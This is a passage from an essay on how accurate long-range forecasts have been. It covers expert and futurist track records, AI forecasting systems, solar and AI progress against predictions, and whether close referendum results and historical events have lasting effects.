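Nobody set up a similar long-range test for technology, so researchers have had to collect old predictions and judge them afterwards. In the best-documented attempt, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye and colleagues compared nine features of such forecasts. Only two made a statistically significant difference, with forecasts being more accurate if they were about nearer dates or used quantitative methods instead of opinion. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods gave more accurate dates.

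One of those researchers, Carie Mullins, had published the data and explained how the team judged each forecast. Because of this openness, Muehlhauser commissioned the team to do a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, but he found its results hard to learn from too. Besides vague wording and missing probabilities, he describes several problems that affect nearly all such collections of forecasts.

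Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967, a forecaster predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers found two sources for the true figure, but the numbers differed substantially, and one source counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard because, as far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers and funders of even the most famous forecasting exercises never checked whether the forecasts were right.

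He also doubts that old forecasts can show which methods work, because nobody assigned the methods at random. People who extrapolated trends may have chosen subjects with steady trends, such as computing speed, and left the harder questions to panels of experts. Quantitative methods might therefore have done better in the study by Fye and colleagues because of the subjects rather than the methods. Muehlhauser also wasn't convinced by the random guessing that Fye and colleagues and Mullins used as a baseline, so the forecasters' success rates are hard to judge.

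In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight judges rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a prediction that made them ask what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% counted as accurate. The judges were impressed by the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. They gave low marks to the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

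Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of their first list of innovations. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each item on it more than an 83% chance, because they also printed a second list of "less likely" innovations with odds of up to five to one in favour. They may have meant only that most items on the first list had a good chance. If they had given every item on that list a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.45, far worse than if they had said 50%.

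This is strong evidence of overconfidence, but we can learn little from it about foresight. Nearly half the innovations on the list came true. If other well-informed people in 1967 would have expected only a fifth of them to, then the list was good even though its probabilities were wrong. Nobody asked those people, so we don't know what they would have expected.

There is a similar argument about the predictions of science fiction writers. The consultancy Arb Research scored those of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy. Of the predictions it could clearly judge, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's had come true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's. In a 2022 post, *The track record of futurists seems … fine*, Karnofsky concluded that Asimov and Clarke had done respectably, and that history doesn't show long-range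 forecasting to be hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu replied the same year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* that the scoring was too generous to loosely worded predictions. He checked several well-known futurists by a stricter standard and found that most were rarely right.

Luu's complaint is serious because a lenient judge can count a vague prediction as a success. But the low scores he gives futurists are no easier to interpret, since a futurist who makes bold predictions should expect most of them to fail. Karnofsky only needs to show that some people have sometimes predicted the future correctly decades ahead, and the nuclear forecasts are better evidence of that than the novelists' predictions.

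### What makes forecasts better

Averaging many people's forecasts is the only way of improving accuracy that anyone has tested at 25 years. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, the average was more accurate than most of the forecasters who contributed to it. The gain was largest at 25 years, probably because forecasts that far ahead contain the most random error.

Averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

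σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 25 forecasts reduces the typical error to a fifth of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a million forecasts can't reduce it below about 71%. An invention that nobody has imagined affects everybody's forecast in the same way, and such inventions become more likely as the horizon grows. Averaging would therefore be least useful against the kind of ignorance Popper described.

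Researchers have measured other improvements only over short periods. Tetlock and colleagues cite gains of 8 to 12% from training forecasters, and of 25 to 40% from selecting superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. There is no evidence that they could also predict events 125 years ahead as well as others predict them 25 years ahead.

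Some forecasting mistakes are errors in arithmetic. If the risk of an event stays at *f* per period, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 10% chance over five years therefore implies a 41% chance over 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than the formula requires, and the nuclear experts came closest. A calculator is enough to correct this, but the answer will be right only if the risk is constant.

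Extrapolating from a trend or a base rate also takes almost no effort, and the experts in Tetlock's 2005 study had trouble forecasting more accurately than it did. Like the compounding formula, extrapolation fails when conditions change, as they did in Detroit.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that asks AI systems to forecast economic and other data series and events on prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which need more judgement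 than the data series.

The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts for the test in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that the humans stopped taking part two years ago. It had already objected, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that many of the questions, such as those on weather and share prices, reward access to data more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

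That objection doesn't apply to a comparison by the forecasting site Metaculus, which had a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of top AI systems answer the same 99 questions in early 2026. The AI team scored 1.25 points less per question than the humans, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. In the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20 points behind. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Then in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

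All these questions had short horizons. The Metaculus contest questions came due between January and May 2026, and a typical one was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but considers its long-range skill unknown. The 25-year study that he calls the lone bright spot tested only people.

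He also doubts that success on ordinary questions carries over to questions about what an action would change. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a correct answer to such a question might not show what the election result would cause. For example, voters may elect the opposition because the economy is already bad, so its victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. Researchers at the institute are therefore testing AI on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes.

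Longtermists need to forecast how their actions will change the future, but they can't replay history with a different choice to check those forecasts. The closest substitute is a randomised trial, which compares people who received some help with similar people who didn't. Across a collection of trials in development economics, the errors in statistical predictions of a programme's effects grew fairly gradually, and roughly linearly, over horizons of 1 to 20 years. This is encouraging for ordinary planning, but the effects of a programme that helps particular families are much easier to track than those of an attempt to change the course of history.

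AI may also offer a way to test long-range forecasting without waiting. For example, researchers could train a system only on text written before 1926, ask it for hundred-year forecasts, and score them today. They would have to make sure that no later knowledge had got into the training data, and they would have far less text to train on. They could also score the forecasts against only one course of events, the one that actually happened.

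### Beyond the reach of the data

David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the prospects for forecasting the far future in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, a forum essay that responds to it, they think forecasting decades or centuries ahead is very hard because data are incomplete and small causes can have disproportionate effects. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney finds it very hard to think of accurate, non-trivial predictions that looked more than a century ahead, and easy to think of failures. This is only weak evidence for pessimism, since hardly anyone has scored such predictions.

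Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the forecasters' scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it further into the future. On that curve, shortly after the 50-year mark, the border forecasters do no better than someone who always says 50%, while the nuclear experts still do better at 100 years. Always saying 50% is a very low standard for such rare events. Someone who answered "no change" to every border question would have beaten it at 25 years.

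The choice of curve matters far more over longer periods. Suppose that forecasters' advantage over guessing falls by half in the first 25 years. If it keeps halving every 25 years, about a trillionth of it will remain after a thousand years. If it instead follows the formula 1/(1 + *t*/25), which also gives one half at 25 years, about 2.4% will remain. At ten years the two curves give 76% and 71%, a difference that a study of a few dozen people could easily miss. Someone who believes the second curve can argue that large stakes make up for the lost accuracy. On the first curve, the stakes would have to be more than twenty billion times larger for the same argument to work.

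More data from the past few decades would narrow this gap only slightly, because the rate of decline may change. The questions worth asking may also change. Tetlock could ask in 1997 about the borders of 2022 because nation states existed in both years. A scholar in 1500 could have forecast which princes would hold which towns, but could not have asked which countries would build nuclear weapons.

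The forecasts that bear most directly on human survival cannot be scored yet, including those for 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 1997, Tetlock's forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within a hundred years. The nuclear experts said 40% on average and the others 42%, so trusting the experts more because of their better short-range record would hardly change the estimate. Unless such an attack happens sooner, nobody can score the nuclear forecasts until 2097, and even then only against a single outcome.

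## Whether technology arrives sooner or later than forecast

Nobody can yet score the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts for 2100, but its participants also made forecasts for the next few years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, and the answers to 38 questions were known by mid-2025. These results help test two assumptions behind the case for planning over a wide range of dates, namely that technology forecasts miss in both directions and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which way a particular one will miss.

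### One group, two kinds of error

The forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and climate technology to improve faster. The institute gives these figures in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as soon as it did | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
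| Average chance given to AI's actual results on four tests, including the olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, in tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in every row. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, so someone who trusted the experts about hydrogen because of their lead on AI would have done worse. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

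The four AI results are weaker evidence than they look. If the errors were independent and each forecast was equally likely to be too low or too high, all four would be too low only one time in sixteen. But the same advances in AI probably raised all four scores, so the forecasters may have made one mistake rather than four.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is usually a good forecast for those, but it would have been a terrible one for the AI tests. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

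The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be, so a planner can't yet use these scores to decide whom to believe about human extinction. This could change when more answers arrive in 2030. One question to be settled then is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

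### Solar and nuclear power

Governments rely on large computer models of energy and the economy when they plan climate policy. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared 2,905 projections from nine teams of modellers with the actual cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. On average, the modellers projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. At the average projected rate, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, but at the actual rate it cost about $20. The International Energy Agency's cost projections were also much too high.

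Errors this uniform are unlikely to be bad luck. Many modellers had set a minimum cost for solar power and limited how quickly countries could install it. Both limits made solar power look more expensive, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the minimums. A government that used these projections as forecasts in 2010 would have badly underrated solar power, though modellers say they aren't meant as forecasts. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, likewise says that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

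Forecasts about nuclear energy have often erred in the other direction. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within twenty years. Seventy years later no fusion plant was selling electricity. Engineers did get fission to work, but for several decades American forecasts of what it would cost were too low by a factor of about three, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?*

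So energy technologies don't consistently arrive later than forecast, or consistently earlier. Way and colleagues suggest a more useful distinction, based on whether a technology's cost keeps falling. Most technologies never get much cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, carbon capture is no cheaper after fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. But in a small group that includes solar panels, batteries and transistors, costs fall by a fairly steady percentage every year for decades.

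A planner in 2010 could have seen that solar panels belonged to the second group, because they had been getting cheaper since the 1950s. Machines that make hydrogen from electricity had a much shorter and more erratic record, so the tournament's forecasters had less evidence to work from. The success of solar power may also have made some of them too hopeful.

### Turning past errors into a range

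Even if a cost has fallen steadily for decades, a planner needs to know how far off a forecast of it could be. Farmer and Lafond measured this by testing a simple rule on past data for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. The rule assumes that a cost will keep falling at its recent average rate. It is a general form of Moore's law, which was originally about the number of transistors on a chip. For each year in the records, they estimated the trend from the latest six years of costs known by then and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check against actual costs.

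Such a forecast can go wrong for two reasons. Unpredictable good and bad years add up, and the forecaster may have misjudged the trend because she had only a few years of data. Farmer and Lafond measure the error in the logarithm of the cost, so that halving and doubling count as equally large misses. If *K* is the typical size of one year's surprise, *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and *τ* is the number of years ahead, the variance of the error is

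*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the bracket comes from yearly surprises and the second from misjudging the trend. The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so it exceeds the first once the forecaster looks more years ahead than her data covers.

Good years and bad years also tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a number *θ*, which multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²). A *θ* of 0.63 fits the past errors best and makes the variance about 1.9 times as large.

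Their example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, *K* was 0.15, and they had 33 yearly changes. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. The central forecast is 0.82 × *e*^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15.
2. The basic variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58.
3. Allowing for runs of good and bad years, the exact formula raises this to 1.07, which is a standard deviation of 1.03.
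4. The 95% range therefore runs from about an eighth of the central forecast to nearly eight times as much, or from 2 cents to a little over $1.10.

There is about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. The chance is this high for such a steady technology because the price strayed far from its trend in the early 2000s, and the method assumes it could do so again.

The same numbers also give a range of dates. Suppose a country in 2013 wanted to know when panels would cost less than 30 cents per watt. The formula gives a 20% chance by about 2019, a 50% chance by 2023, and an 80% chance by about 2033. An unusually fast fall in price brings the date forward by about four years, while an equally unusual slow one delays it by about ten. Technologies can therefore miss their forecast dates by more years when they arrive late than when they arrive early, even if forecasters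 aren't biased about the speed of progress. Ord's broad distribution for AI is lopsided in the same way.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the rule predicted, though few of their records were long enough to test it. This is good evidence that forecasts err in both directions, but the sample was selected with hindsight. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't reliably fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster in 1965 couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out. The range describes technologies that kept improving, so a forecaster who isn't sure her technology will keep improving has to allow for more disappointment.

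Way and colleagues use a related rule called the experience curve, or Wright's law, under which a technology's cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. They report that researchers have tested the rule's error range on about 50 technologies and 6,000 past forecasts, and that the actual errors matched it closely up to 20 years ahead. They are 95% confident that solar electricity will cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world moves quickly to clean energy.

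Under this rule, a planner has to forecast production as well as cost, which is harder, but a government may be able to bring the date forward by buying a lot of panels. The two rules are about equally accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that they usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### AI in 2025 and 2026

AI progress has no measure as convenient as dollars per watt, so forecasters mostly predict scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Early in 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict several of these scores for the end of the year, along with some wider effects of AI. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

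| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

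These forecasters were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group, they still underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew nearly fivefold. Even from the right starting point, tripling would have produced only about $19 billion. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them sooner.

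*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had the best AI fixing 85% of the faults in a software test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

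The estimated pace of progress depends on the averaging method. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those are about computing power, which the writers thought was too many. In mid-2026 they estimated that progress was at 70 to 90% of the forecast pace. By then they had dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so some of the apparent speedup may come from the change in which predictions they counted.

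The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers from March 2027, but according to 80,000 Hours (2026), its writers expected this about a year and a half later, around September 2028. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would happen in about March 2028, which is later than in the scenario but slightly earlier than the writers forecast. However, they also expect growth in computing power to slow, which could delay it until closer to their forecast date.

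A broader group of experts has been too cautious in forecasting AI's benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and 60 superforecasters. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late 2025 survey in which panelists forecast the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a new OpenAI model scored 33%. That was only five of the set's 15 problems, but it matched the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

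In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of programming tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The best system at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

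The panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier, but their timelines remained long. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they ever did agree, a median date of 2050. Experts who predicted benchmark progress too late may also be predicting AGI too late. The benchmark errors don't establish this, though, because the panel's definition of AGI requires AI to beat most professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost, and a benchmark covers very little of that.

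Forecasters who tried to learn from their errors haven't always moved their dates in the right direction. During 2025, several *AI 2027* forecasters thought progress was a little slow and pushed their dates later. In early 2026, AI improved faster than they expected, and two of them moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Metaculus users also pushed back their forecast for a strong form of AGI during 2025, from July 2031 to November 2033.

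### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day, using several programs that check every step.

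Most forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved were far too late. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus users were forecasting 2035 just before the announcement, and had been forecasting the 2040s in July. He notes that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real opinions were probably closer. He also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who suggested "maybe 2050" five weeks before the proof. Although Tao misjudged the most famous problem in mathematics, he was roughly right about AI's progress in the field as a whole. He had told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI might settle thousands of conjectures, a few of them well known.

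A few people did much better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won about six weeks before the deadline. Before the proof, the odds on a prediction market with 16 traders, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, implied a 23% chance that AI would prove it alone or with human help. With so many people guessing, somebody was likely to be close, so these successes don't show that anyone knew how to predict the date.

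The expert panel had answered a broader question, about whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000 for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast was about 20% for both experts and superforecasters. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, explains why he said 40% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave most weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, released a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations that describe how fluids flow in September 2026, a few months later than Hassabis had suggested.

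Mayland's forecast for 2027 was 2%. The Clay institute doesn't recognise a solution until two years after publication, so it can't recognise a proof from November 2026 before late 2028. His forecast will very likely be correct, but someone who didn't know about the rule would have thought it meant that AI was nowhere near solving such a problem. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had a median of December 2035, similarly requires a journal to publish the result, and the AI has to work without human help. Planners who rely on such forecasts should check whether the date is when something becomes possible or when an institution agrees that it has happened.

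Predictions about the proof are also a poor sample of AI forecasts in general. People revisited them because the proof was so surprising, and nobody revisits predictions of breakthroughs that haven't come in the same way. Some people may also have overreacted to the proof. Within about a week, the chance on a prediction market that somebody will settle P versus NP, another of the seven problems, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he also thinks the first figure was too low and has no strong opinion about the second.

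### Capability early, use late?

One popular summary is that AI becomes capable sooner than people expect but useful later than they expect. 80,000 Hours quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who said that models keep getting more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, but more useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones. If that pattern were stable, planners could correct for it by assuming that AI's capabilities will arrive earlier than forecast and its effects later.

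Such a pattern may arise because a company can raise a test score by itself, but needs vehicles, permits and public tolerance in each city to run driverless taxis. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027, while Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 2.2%. The actual share in 2027 will be a good test of whether experts expect AI to spread too quickly.

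But the pattern has failed in some well-measured cases. AI revenue, a fairly direct measure of whether people find AI useful enough to pay for, grew about twice as much as even enthusiasts expected. The models that overestimated the cost of solar power also underestimated how much of it the world would install. Both the AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on the software test, which is a benchmark.

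Ease of production and use may also help explain why some technologies came earlier than forecast and others later. Factories make small solar panels by the million, and customers can try AI over the internet in minutes. Engineers build large nuclear reactors and carbon capture plants only a few at a time, so they have fewer chances to learn from mistakes. This explanation fits most of the cases here, but with so few cases, many others would fit too, and hydrogen came late even though its equipment also comes in small units.

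For now, who made a forecast is a better guide to whether it will prove early or late. Between 2022 and 2026, broad panels of experts and superforecasters repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. People who already expected fast progress were about right or, in the case of *AI 2027*, somewhat too early. A planner can reasonably treat the panels' benchmark forecasts as late and the other group's as early, and plan mostly for dates in between. But all this evidence comes from four years in which AI improved very quickly. If progress slowed, the same correction would make her forecasts worse, as it did for those who revised their dates during 2025.

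She can also ask whether her decision depends on the date when a capability exists or the date when people use it. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that during 2025 OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of how much its models could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, which it did. A single malicious user might be enough to cause a disaster, so a health ministry preparing for such an attack should plan around the date when the capability exists. The country deciding when to stop training doctors to read X-rays should plan around the date when hospitals use AI for it. That could be years later, but given the revenue figures, it would be risky to count on a long delay.

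## Whether the effects of deliberate action last

Someone who gets a law passed or founds a school needs the change to last and to be one that nobody else would soon have made anyway, but she doesn't need to know when a new technology will arrive. Tarsney calls these two requirements persistence and complement persistence, and they largely determine whether his imaginary grant is worth more than vitamins. Researchers can observe both over decades and, with much more difficulty, over centuries.

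### Laws that barely passed

The number of old laws still in force is weak evidence of whether the campaigns for them mattered. A state that voted by a large majority to restrict child labour in 1910 would probably restrict it today even if that vote had never taken place. Comparing it with a state that voted the other way doesn't help much either, because voters in the two states already differed.

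The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by studying close votes. He traced the history of more than 800 policies on which American states held referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is much like one that wins 49.5%, and rain on polling day might have reversed either result. If narrow winners and narrow losers are otherwise alike on average, any later difference between them comes from the vote.

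A hundred years later, just under 80% of the proposals that had narrowly passed were in force. So were just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed, because their supporters had got them through on a later attempt. Out of 100 narrow victories, about 80 laws survive the century, but about 40 of those would have existed anyway, so the victory still makes a difference in about 40 cases. The gap between winners and losers shrinks from about 100 percentage points to about 40. Repeals account for about 20 points of that drop, and the losing side's later success accounts for the other 40. Campaigners therefore had more reason to worry that their victory was unnecessary than that it would be overturned.

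Most of the catching up happened in the first few decades. Freitas-Groff estimates that a narrow victory adds at least 100 years, on average, to the time a policy is in force. People who estimate the value of political campaigns for charities had typically assumed about five years. One reader objected that these estimators may choose a short period because laws can stop mattering while still on the books. Freitas-Groff replied that he could accept 50 to 100 years for that reason, but not five to ten.

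He thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. After the vote, campaigners and politicians move on, and few return to repeal a law that passed or to retry one that failed. The effects of measures that had attracted a lot of news coverage did not last as long. When the losers do try again, they can succeed. In local votes on land conservation, towns that narrowly rejected a measure went on to pass about 0.28 more measures, on average, than towns that narrowly approved one.

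Only votes from before the late 1920s are old enough to show effects after a century, so the hundred-year figure depends on a small part of the sample, from one country with unusually stable institutions. The results for Congress and for other countries look similar but cover fewer cases and shorter periods. Bills that failed in Congress also often passed later in a weaker form. Popular measures are more likely to pass eventually, and in Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for measures with more than 55% support.

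A bigger limitation for longtermists is that he recorded only whether a law was in force, not whether it did any good. Bad laws presumably last as long as good ones. Someone who can't tell whether her law will help or harm people gains nothing from learning that it will probably still be in force after she dies.

### Slave trades and pogroms

Economists have looked for longer-term effects in persistence studies, which compare places today with the same places centuries ago. In 2008 Nathan Nunn reported that the African countries that lost the most people to slave traders between 1400 and 1900, relative to their area, were the poorest in 2000. Poverty might instead have made some countries easier to raid, so he also tested for a causal effect using each country's distance from the slave markets. This distance influenced how many people the traders took, but he argued that it shouldn't otherwise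 affect incomes today.

In *Persistence Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth defend their earlier finding that German towns which attacked their Jewish communities during the Black Death, in 1348 and 1349, were more anti-Semitic between the world wars, nearly 600 years later. Joseph Francis had used large language models to recode their sources and concluded that the result was fragile. They reply that most of the individual outcomes remain statistically significant even with his data.

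Kelly (2019) raises a more general objection in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Rich towns tend to have rich neighbours, and towns that held heresy trials in the Middle Ages probably had neighbours that held them too. When two things both cluster geographically, their clusters will often overlap by chance. The usual statistical tests count every town as independent evidence, so a few chance overlaps look like hundreds of confirmations.

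To see how much this matters, Kelly generated pairs of unrelated random maps and compared them at 200 places. When places up to about a third of the map's width apart resembled each other, nearly half of the comparisons passed a test that only 5% should have passed. He then replaced the historical data in 27 leading persistence studies with random maps, and only about a quarter of the results held up. Nunn's was one of them, since random maps explained modern incomes better than the slave trade did in at most 1% of simulations. The pogrom result did not hold up, because random maps did better than the real history about half the time.

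Kelly later rewrote the paper with Timothy Conley, who helped invent the corrections economists use for this problem. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) also allowed for broad regional trends, such as the difference between northern and southern Italy, and grouped the places in each study into a few large blocks, usually four. Only two of 30 studies still had an effect significant at the usual 5% level. The pogrom study came close this time, with a *p*-value of 0.07. Nunn's *p*-value was 0.24, or 0.09 with a less cautious method that seemed adequate for his data.

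The two studies swapped verdicts partly because the later paper tested different versions of their calculations, with more control variables. That is a reason not to rely on either verdict about a single study. Nunn had only 52 countries, and a real effect could easily fail a test that sorts so few into four blocks. Conley and Kelly say that a failed test doesn't show there is no effect. They think history's influence may be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data aren't enough to tell which.

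Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, questions the criticisms and concludes that persistence is real, though he accepts that researchers often pick the wrong cause or search until something looks significant. He finds studies more believable when they compare the same thing in two periods, such as hatred of Jews, because parents can pass on an attitude to their children. Studies that explain modern incomes by something quite different need a convincing account of every step in between. The pogrom study also matched towns by location in one of its tests, which partly answers Kelly.

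*Persistence* (2023), a review on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, repeated the analysis in seven of these studies and concluded that together they provide moderate evidence of long-term effects. Nunn's causal result disappeared when the reviewer controlled for the countries' prosperity before colonisation. In a rough average of the causal estimates, a historical difference of one standard deviation produced a modern difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. A cause of that strength accounts for only about 1% (0.11²) of the variation between places today.

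Even the strongest persistence study would be only indirect evidence for longtermism, because the effects it measures were unintended. Slave traders did not intend to make Africa poor in 2000, and the people who attacked their Jewish neighbours in 1349 did not intend to influence later German elections. These studies can show that terrible events have effects lasting centuries, but not that people can choose what those effects will be.

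### Oaks, coal, dikes and ozone

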